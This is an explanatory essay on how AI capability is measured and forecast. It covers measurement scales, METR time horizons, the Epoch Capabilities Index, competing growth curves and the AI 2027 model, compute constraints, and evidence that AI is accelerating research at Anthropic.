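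*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains that the psychologist S. S. Stevens defined each type of scale by the changes to the numbers that turn one legitimate version of the scale into another. Converting a plank's length from inches to centimetres is one such change.

An ordinal scale fixes only the order. *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a summary of Stevens's classification of scales, gives the hardness of minerals as an example. Diamond gets 10 and corundum 9 because diamond scratches corundum, but 50 and 9 would work just as well. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. A rise from 20 to 30 °C equals a rise from 30 to 40 °C, and the two are still equal in Fahrenheit (68 to 86 and 86 to 104). But 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C, as the Fahrenheit values, 68 and 50, make obvious.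 A ratio scale also has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. Length and temperature in kelvins are examples. A two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank in any unit.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 10, 20 and 30 on an ordinal scale. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, and progress seems to speed up. Taking square roots gives 3.2, 4.5 and 5.5, and progress seems to slow down. All three sets of scores rank the models in the same order, which is the only thing an ordinal scale measures.

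To say whether progress is steady, accelerating or slowing, we need an interval scale. With one, we could also find that each year's gain was double the last, as in exponential growth. But "twice as capable" and "doubling every four months" need a ratio scale, because whether something has doubled depends on where zero is.

### The case against a unit of capability

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that AI capability has no interval scale, let alone a ratio scale. Any measurement takes two steps, from the test result to the skill tested and from that skill to whatever we care about. For sprinting, both steps are reliable, so someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. In football, Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than a child in a playground, but no unit exists for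 comparing the two gaps.

A loose connection between test scores and capability is enough for ranking. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't show that she is 50% better. Measuring how much better she is would require a connection that is almost a law of nature. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it gets the last fraction of a percent right, with an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs, which might transform the world even if it rarely succeeds. Ten more points on a test could therefore make very little difference in one case and nearly all the difference in the other.

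Epoch AI describes the Epoch Capabilities Index as linear, but its equal steps come from the logistic curve that converts benchmark scores into capability. On every benchmark, the curve treats going from 50% to 73% as the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. Lewis compares this to IQ, where test makers rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the size of a step from 115 to 130 is partly a convention.

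He concedes that a different curve would barely change the broad picture. The models' index scores correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks, so plotting ranks would give a similar graph. But rank is a poor measure of the speed of progress, because a company could appear to speed up progress by splitting one big release into a hundred small ones.

His deeper worry is that benchmark makers respond to the models. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks became better at separating models of nearly equal ability, scores could keep rising at the old pace. The index can be used to distinguish this case from real progress only if every benchmark's curve is assumed to have the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Ho and colleagues also estimate from the index that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about half as big as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though many users thought the first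 was bigger. They suggest that sparse data on older models may explain the mismatch, while Lewis thinks the sizes of the steps are only products of the method.

Better tests would solve only part of this problem. If every benchmark separated models equally sharply, each extra point of ability would multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. That would be an interval scale, but it would measure success at answering questions rather than capability. The best chess engines, for example, never lose to a human, so their odds of beating one are practically infinite, but few people would call them infinitely better players.

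### One picture on two axes

The capability index has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on differently scaled vertical axes, even though one looks like steady improvement and the other like explosive growth.

Ho and colleagues had already found a formula connecting the two. On the scale of their original index, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a model's horizon H in minutes is roughly

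H = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is its capability score. The formula accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours. Because C is in the exponent, adding 0.19 to it always doubles the horizon, so a straight line in C is an exponential curve in H.

The choice of axis changes which model was halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On the index, the halfway point is 2.13, close to the score of o1-mini, which came out in September 2024. Measured in time, the halfway point is about 92 minutes, which corresponds to an index score of 2.47. That is the score of o4-mini, which came out seven months later.

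Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completes and got a graph much like the one of log horizons, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six more percentage points. Tasks spread evenly across doublings in length would give nearly the same figure. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings, and 100 points divided by 16.7 is 6.0.

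The exponential is still real, since better models do complete tasks that take people many times longer. But Lewis proposes that it has more to do with people than with AI, because the time a person needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task. An adult recalls an answer from the multiplication tables much faster than a child who hasn't memorised them can work it out. The same adult might need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do far more quickly.

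Suppose each extra unit of difficulty doubles the time people need for a task, and every four months AI can handle tasks one unit harder. The task horizon then doubles every four months, although AI is improving at a constant rate on the difficulty scale.

Research on human response times gives the idea some support. Times for the same task typically differ between people by factors rather than by fixed numbers of minutes. METR (2026) modelled its testers' times this way, and the model fitted reasonably well. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code, so a task's length depends on who does it.

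This doesn't prove that capability grows linearly. Time may be the true measure, and we may underestimate large differences in ability just as our ears compress large differences in loudness. Lewis accepts that the numbers are consistent with either measure and calls the choice a matter of taste. He thinks intuition favours the logarithm of time, since few people would say a doctoral student's mathematical ability is several orders of magnitude greater than a child's.

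### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

His test case takes the exponential reading literally and treats capability as proportional to the horizon. In the data he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes (METR's January figure was 320) and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. On that reading, one routine update would have added 426 minutes' worth of capability, more than the 293 added by all earlier progress, from the first computers through Opus 4.5.

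The table shows how far each model had come along the way from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, using METR's published horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon | Distance covered in hours | Distance covered in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 0.5% | 47% |
| o3 | 2 hours | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 30% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 minutes | 41% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 100% | 100% |

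The last step is 59% of the distance measured in hours but 9% measured in doublings, which is closer to how most people would describe a version update.

The example relies on an uncertain number. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon is 431 minutes, which would make the step only about half as large as all earlier progress. At 80% reliability, it is about 40% as large. But Lewis's argument doesn't depend on this pair of models, because in any exponential trend the gain over the latest doubling time equals all earlier progress. By the same reasoning, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

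Discounting the horizons doesn't avoid the odd conclusion either. If AI manages only a tenth of the measured horizon on real work, the two figures become 29 and 72 minutes, and the step of 43 minutes between them is still larger than the 29 before it. Adding a constant to every horizon wouldn't change the size of any step. Only a transformation that bends the curve, such as taking logarithms, avoids the conclusion, and the growth may then no longer be exponential.

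The conclusion is odd only if the horizon is supposed to measure capability in general. The statement "the horizon grew by more than its entire previous length" is true of task length, and it is no more puzzling than a bank balance that doubles, so that the latest gain equals all the earlier ones combined.

### The acceleration of 2024

The capability index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI treats the two findings as consistent. Lewis suggests that both accelerations could come from how researchers joined easier tests to harder ones.

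In METR's suite, the easiest quarter or so of the tasks are mostly single steps, and most of the rest are longer software tasks with many steps. Small improvements in reliability have a much larger effect on tasks with many steps. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 95% to 98%, its score on one-step tasks rises by 3 points, but its chance of completing a task of 20 such steps rises from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 67% (0.98²⁰). The score of a model that improved at a constant rate would therefore rise slowly while it was finishing the short tasks and faster once it reached the long ones. Lewis finds that the leading models' scores did start to rise faster after passing about 25%, close to where the short tasks end.

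METR's method can't correct for this, because it fits a separate slope for each model but not for each task. METR's analysis of modelling assumptions lists task-specific slopes as a reasonable change that METR did not try. Trying them would directly test Lewis's idea. The idea would also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 9 when its failures on short tasks are changed to successes. Without those failures, the fitted curve can follow the steeper pattern of the long tasks.

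Lewis's argument is harder to apply to Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates a slope for every benchmark, so steeper slopes alone shouldn't change the index's trend. Lewis therefore adds that many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and he finds that their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older ones. If the mix of tests moved towards what reasoning models do best, the index would count their special strengths as general capability.

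Epoch AI thinks the models really did improve faster, because companies began training them to reason and used more reinforcement learning. The index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That gap could arise because reasoning models are better or because the tests favour them. WeirdML showed no acceleration, but this doesn't settle the question either. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark's unusual conditions explain the result, while Lewis points out that it is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope and no join between old and new tests.

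Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. Benchmarks may have become sharper and the index may have correctly accounted for it, or older benchmarks may only look less sharp because most of the models tested on them were near the top or bottom of the range. For now, the agreement between the two measures weakly supports a general acceleration, because one flaw could have produced both results.

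Even if he is right, the forecast dates for long horizons wouldn't necessarily move later. The recent, faster rate would be the normal rate for multi-step tasks, and the seven-month doubling time would be too long because it includes single-step tasks. METR's November 2026 update has since added much longer tasks, which creates another join between sets of tasks on the scale. Lewis had warned in August that extending the scale upwards would be very difficult, partly because different people supply the times for the old and new tasks.

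### Uses that survive

The best reply to Lewis on time horizons is that an hour of human work is meaningful in itself. METR's original paper, first titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), proposed the measure because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Hours have a true zero, and employers pay for them. If the human testers were faster, every horizon would be shorter, but the doubling time would stay the same. It is therefore legitimate to say, about METR's kind of task, that the task length AI can handle half the time doubles every four months.

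If the task horizon doubles every four months, AI does not necessarily become twice as useful in that time. In his note on the chart's limitations, Kwa warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take more human work to fix.

Forecasts of danger often don't need a unit of capability. To predict when AI will cross a threshold, a forecaster needs a measure that rises with capability, the value that marks the threshold, and the date when the measure will reach that value. Rescaling the measure moves the curve and the threshold together, so the date stays the same. The premise that growth in capability can be measured holds for these forecasts, because a quantity can track capability without being proportional to it.

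The axis still matters when forecasters choose which line to extend. Suppose the horizon was 10 hours a year ago and is 40 hours now, and the threshold is 160 hours. A straight line on a logarithmic axis reaches the threshold in one year, and a straight line on an ordinary axis takes four. Past data can help forecasters choose between them, though knowing the true unit of capability wouldn't settle the choice. METR compared the two on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential curve fitted far better. Lewis raises a different objection, that using thresholds can postpone the hard question of whether a month-long horizon, or some amount of effective compute, would transform the world. The translation premise is that it would, and someone has to show this.

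Trends can also predict test scores, whether or not a point on the index stands for a fixed amount of capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an index of 174 should score about 35%. A year later, on the current trend, a model should be 14 points higher and score about 69%. Researchers can check such a forecast against the actual score. Ho and colleagues ran a check of this kind and found that a line extended from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models. Their estimate of algorithmic progress doesn't depend on how much better one score is than another either, because it compares the compute needed to reach the same score.

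Claims about the size of a gain in capability fail. Neither chart can establish that one model is twice as capable as another, that AI is halfway to human level, or that general progress is speeding up or slowing down. Aschenbrenner's expectation of a second jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 has the same problem. Two increases in compute can be equal in orders of magnitude, but there is no scale for judging whether the two jumps in ability are equal. His forecast would have to rest on a particular threshold instead, such as doing an AI researcher's job.

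Lewis prefers economic measures, which he considers the least bad because people already know why they matter. Money has a true zero and a real unit, but that doesn't make monetary trends safe to extrapolate. A commenter on his post noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

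## Which curve to extend: exponential, flattening or steepening

A curve can fit all the data so far and still be the wrong one to extend. For example, if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its current exponential rate, it would match the rest of the world economy in three years, which few people expect. Forecasters disagree about whether growth in time horizons will stay exponential, flatten or speed up, and the choice of curve can shift the forecast date of a milestone by decades.

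### Three curves through the same points

Let H₀ be today's horizon, d the current doubling time and t the time from now. Exponential growth gives

H = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

A logistic curve adds a ceiling, K:

H = K / (1 + (K/H₀ − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

A logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential while the task horizon, H, is far below the ceiling, K. The proportional growth rate falls as H rises, and when H reaches half of K, the rate is half what it was at the start.

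Growth is superexponential if the doubling time itself shrinks. In the simplest version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time that the previous one took. The first n doublings then take

t = d · (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = d · (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

However large n becomes, t never exceeds d/(1 − r). Infinitely many doublings occur within that time, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The timelines model behind AI 2027 used a curve of this kind, starting in 2025 from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, with r = 0.9. The table compares this curve with an exponential from the same start, leaving out the model's other adjustments.

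| Doublings | 80% horizon | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 131 working years | 90 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 134,000 working years | 135 | 43.1 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 45 |

When the exponential reaches 256 hours, about a month and a half of work, the other curve reaches infinity. The time it takes to get there depends only on d and r, and is 90 months with r = 0.95 and 30 months with r = 0.85.

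Past data do little to distinguish the three curves. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026, roughly GPT-6 Astra's level, with a doubling time of four months, a ceiling of 1,000 hours for the logistic curve and an r of 0.9 for the superexponential.

| | Exponential | Logistic | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 1.3 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Horizon in November 2025 | 5 hours | 5.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
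| Reaches a working month | July 2027 | August 2027 | July 2027 |
| Reaches a working year | October 2028 | Never | May 2028 |
| Reaches 100 working years | December 2030 | Never | April 2029 |

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 2.8 to 12 hours, which includes all three curves' values for that month. The superexponential's value for March 2025 is above the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a bend this strong probably didn't start that early, though a weaker or later one would fit. The curves reach a horizon of one working month within about six weeks of one another and diverge widely only at longer horizons, so the choice of curve matters most to someone who thinks danger begins at horizons far longer than today's.

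A computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym made the same point in 2025 with METR's actual data. Two superexponential curves, each with three fitted parameters, matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

### What happens if compute growth slows

The best-developed argument for flattening starts from the fact that computing power and time horizons have grown together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon H depends on effective compute, A · F. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency, A, improves through experiments, which use computing power of their own, X, and that ideas get harder to find as A rises. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of A settles at a fixed multiple, m, of the growth rate of X. The horizon then grows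 as follows:

growth of H = ε · (growth of F + m · growth of X)

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If a company always splits its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, F and X grow at the same rate, g, and

growth of H = ε · (1 + m) · g

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the paper infers that ε is constant too. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, and if compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. These rates are logarithmic, so halving fourfold annual growth gives twofold annual growth. A seven-month doubling time for horizons would become 14 months.

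To test whether ε is constant, they used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but were trained with nearly the same methods. On logarithmic axes, the plot of horizon against compute was close to a straight line, with similar slopes in both families. The slope gives an estimate for ε of about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The line flattened slightly at the top. They don't regard evidence from two families as decisive.

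The forecast of future compute uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which stay close to the old trend until about 2028 and then fall below it. Under that slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The slowdown delays longer horizons and higher reliability more because AI reaches the easier milestones before it starts. If the slight flattening in the two model families is real, the delays grow, and even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

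The model's most debatable assumption is that only computing power limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems doing research improve AI without more hardware. Including human labour makes less difference. When Whitfill and colleagues added it, using estimates for OpenAI, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The starting point is also out of date. At the recent pace, horizons would reach a working month in mid-2027 and a working year in late 2028. OpenAI's projected slowdown would start too late to delay the working-month horizon much, though it could still delay longer horizons by years. The theory also has trouble explaining the recent speed-up. If horizons now double much faster than they did before 2024 and compute growth hasn't risen to match, something other than compute must explain the difference.

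### Money, power and chips

A company can't multiply its spending on computing forever. If the cost of a cluster started at $100 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion after three years. Better chips reduce the cost, but someone still has to make, house and power them.

Electricity supply is one early sign of whether growth in training compute will slow. In 2025, a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected compute to stay on trend until individual companies completed one-gigawatt data-centre campuses in 2026, with the effects visible in new models through 2027. The commenter saw too few plans for five-gigawatt campuses by 2028 to be confident that the trend would continue after that. Even if those campuses were built, power would grow only about 2.2-fold a year, so more efficient chips would have to provide the rest of the growth in compute.

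Forecasters who model these limits usually expect a gradual slowdown. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then twofold in 2030, slowing to 1.25-fold a year in 2058. Under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues, the horizon's doubling time would be about 1.4 times as long in 2030 and more than four times as long by 2058. A 4.3-month doubling time would become about six months and then 18.

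The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, also expects a slowdown. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists chip production, investment, energy and hiring as possible limits. So far, money looks like less of a constraint than the group expected. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, though the group expected growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year from then on. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote the update, had also raised his expectations for AI companies' capital spending since December. Revenue growing that fast can pay for much larger clusters, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to build power stations and chip factories.

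### Was the growth since 2024 a one-off?

Another argument for flattening is that companies cannot keep scaling up reinforcement learning as rapidly as they began to in 2024. At first it used a small part of the compute for training a model, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and the share for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold, or about 28-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so its growth has to fall back towards fourfold a year.

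In the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, said he had considered whether the faster trend was the start of superexponential growth. He leaned against this because other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, and no theory predicts superexponential growth for those. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not.

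If growth speeds up temporarily and then returns to its old rate, every later milestone still arrives earlier. For example, two years at four months per doubling produce six doublings, which would take three and a half years at seven months each, so later milestones would arrive 18 months early. The comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that they would arrive less than a year early, assuming the speedup would end soon after mid-2025.

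The longest measured horizon grew from about 5 hours in November 2025 to about 40 a year later, doubling roughly every four months. Forecasters who had relied on the slower trend, such as Cotra, guessed too low. This growth is evidence against an early end to the boost from reinforcement learning, but the boost could still end once reinforcement learning takes up most of the compute, which may not have happened yet. If the doubling time returned to seven months now, the horizon would reach a working year in early 2030 instead of late 2028.

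### Why doublings might get easier

The main theoretical argument for steepening is that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. An exponential has a finite value on every date, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must first have grown faster than any exponential. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* relies on this argument, although it describes the matter as confusing and lets users choose an exponential instead.

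The argument depends on how a horizon is defined. METR defines it by a fixed success rate, so an AI that is better than every human would still have a finite horizon if it failed more often as tasks got longer. The AI 2027 forecasters had already conceded this in their original write-up, but said that an extremely long horizon would still lend the idea some support.

If an AI's horizon is defined as the task length at which it stops being more reliable than people, that horizon can become infinite. It doubles 1/(1 − k) times as often as the 50% horizon, where k is the steepness of the human success curve divided by the steepness of the AI's. When k is 0.9, it doubles ten times as often. Once k reaches 1, an AI that is ahead on short tasks stays ahead on all longer ones, so its horizon is infinite.

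Near that point the results become extreme. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from one such calculation, a figure equal to 3.7 million working years. Its author accepts that such estimates are very sensitive to how well the human testers did. The paper's more modest main conclusion is that a trend at fixed reliability probably understates how fast AI is approaching human performance on long tasks.

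Even if the horizon must become infinite one day, the argument doesn't establish when the doublings will start getting shorter, or by how much. To estimate that, the AI 2027 forecasters relied partly on a judgement about skills. They argued that a two-day project requires skills that a one-day project doesn't, but that a two-month project requires few skills beyond those needed for a one-month project. They guessed that going from a week to a year might be half as hard as going from an hour to a week. Each step is between five and six doublings, and 0.9 raised to the fifth or sixth power is a little over a half, so the guess is consistent with r = 0.9.

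The physicist doubted this. An amateur can often finish a week-long job by following tutorials, while a year-long one may require years of experience. Language models also learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. Neither side had measurements of how much harder each doubling is.

### The AI 2027 timelines model and its critic

The AI 2027 forecasters gave the superexponential and exponential curves a probability of about 40% each. They extended each curve to the 80% horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need, which Eli Lifland put at ten years of work and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. They then added time for such a system to become cheap and fast, and shortened the whole forecast to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

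On the superexponential curve, disagreement about the threshold hardly matters. The curve takes about 29 months to reach a task horizon of a month and a half and about 37 months to reach one of ten years, which is 80 times as long. On the exponential curve, getting from the first threshold to the second takes 28 months. The starting horizon also matters much less on the superexponential curve. When a Reddit user changed it in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

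The physicist's critique began with this curve. The forecasters fixed r at 0.9 with no uncertainty, though it was among the most important numbers in the model, and they also treated the starting horizon as exact. They argued in support of the curve that companies now release models sooner after training them. The physicist showed that this shorter delay would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Once the adjustment for AI-assisted research was included, even the "exponential" version was superexponential, and the median curves fitted METR's historical data poorly.

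A graph that the group had shared widely didn't come from the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction per doubling where the model used 10%, and the graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better. Lifland accepted that the graph didn't represent the model. In August 2025, *tdko's shortform* compared the graph's superexponential line with GPT-5 anyway. The line showed an 80% horizon of four hours for the end of that year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes, more than three doublings shorter.

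The forecasters preferred a second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best human score, 1.5, on the research benchmark RE-Bench. They fitted a logistic curve to past scores, assuming a ceiling of 2.0. When the physicist let the data determine the ceiling, the fit implied that AI scores were already close to their maximum. With any ceiling below 1.5, AI would never reach the human score. The simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead of the fitted curve, though Lifland described those estimates as informed by the fit.

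The group offered the physicist $500 for finding the mistakes and promised to correct most of them. It still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, said that no better forecast existed and invited critics to build one. The physicist declined, arguing that any such model would also be very shaky and that plans should hold up under extreme uncertainty. That is sound advice for planning, but anyone deciding how urgent a precaution is will still use some estimate of the date, even if they don't state it.

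Lifland soon revised the model to include uncertainty in r, and in December 2025 the group replaced it with a new model that kept the superexponential curve. With his median parameters and superexponential growth, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, about two of the five added years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated the early speed-up. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and new estimates of the horizon trend and other parameters each added about a year.

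### One parameter and two decades

One of the December model's 33 parameters, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", plays the role of r, but it applies to the effective compute each doubling needs rather than directly to time. When it is 1, horizons grow exponentially with effective compute, and when it is below 1, each doubling is easier than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI for coding.

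Kokotajlo's own settings show the same sensitivity on a smaller scale. With them, the forecast date for the automated coder is 2029 if growth is superexponential and 2034 if it is exponential. Keeping exponential growth but using the recent doubling time of about four months moves the date to 2030. A fast exponential can therefore give nearly the same date as a superexponential curve that starts more slowly.

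Kwa suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate the parameter. His simpler model for METR has eight parameters and doesn't use horizons. In it, the share of AI research that AI can automate rises along a logistic curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. Although Kwa deliberately excluded superexponential growth, the model's median date for automating 99% of AI research is late 2032. A forecast of very capable AI in the early 2030s therefore doesn't require the superexponential curve that the physicist attacked. It still depends on how quickly effective compute turns into automated work, and Kwa's estimate of that is an educated guess.

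### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

The group's forecasts moved earlier again over the following months. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the group had reduced its reliance on time horizons because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would have, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would steepen.

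The method it now preferred extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the method extends uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and leads to May 2028. His overall forecast was earlier, because it also drew on the group's full model. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for an automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development:

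| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three agree closely about the earliest plausible date, while their latest dates are 40 years apart.

On 10 November 2026, after METR's estimate that AI had accelerated progress at Anthropic, the group moved its forecasts again. It now focused on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance before 2029. All the authors of the November update think it will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that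 AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Lifland and colleagues compared several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight line through AI's recent gains in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
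| Research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the measured acceleration | February 2027 |

Some of these methods assume no further acceleration and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. With the threshold this close, the shape of the curve matters less than it did in 2025, compared with the current rate and the position of the threshold. The methods aren't independent in how they estimate either one, because several draw on Anthropic's own figures or its employees' reports, which the group admits may be too optimistic. The full model had also given the observed acceleration a chance of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive ones, and discarding the runs that disagree with the observation doesn't fix whatever made that probability so low.

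Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He warns that when growth is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can change the dates greatly. Even without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

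## Extrapolating acceleration when AI speeds up AI research

Small differences in acceleration matter more now that AI does part of the research that improves AI. If better models speed up researchers, who then build the next models sooner, the growth rate rises along with the models' ability. A trend line fitted to years when people did nearly all the research would then underestimate later progress. But if each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the extra help from AI may only keep the pace steady.

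### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

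Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. That range is a judgement, although some summaries present it as a confidence interval.

The comparison period also tends to be misreported. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report (Chan and Huamani, 2026), compares the pace with a year earlier, but METR's baseline covers 19 months. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is.

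The published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the best scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

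The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The two indexes also seem to differ in content. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's.

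METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

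Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public data are therefore much better evidence that the pace has increased than that AI caused the increase.

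Still, METR's result went against some informed expectations. Mowshowitz points out that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version had a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold gain in labour

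Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if capabilities are improving twice as fast, researchers must be working about ten times faster. This estimate depends on several assumptions. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

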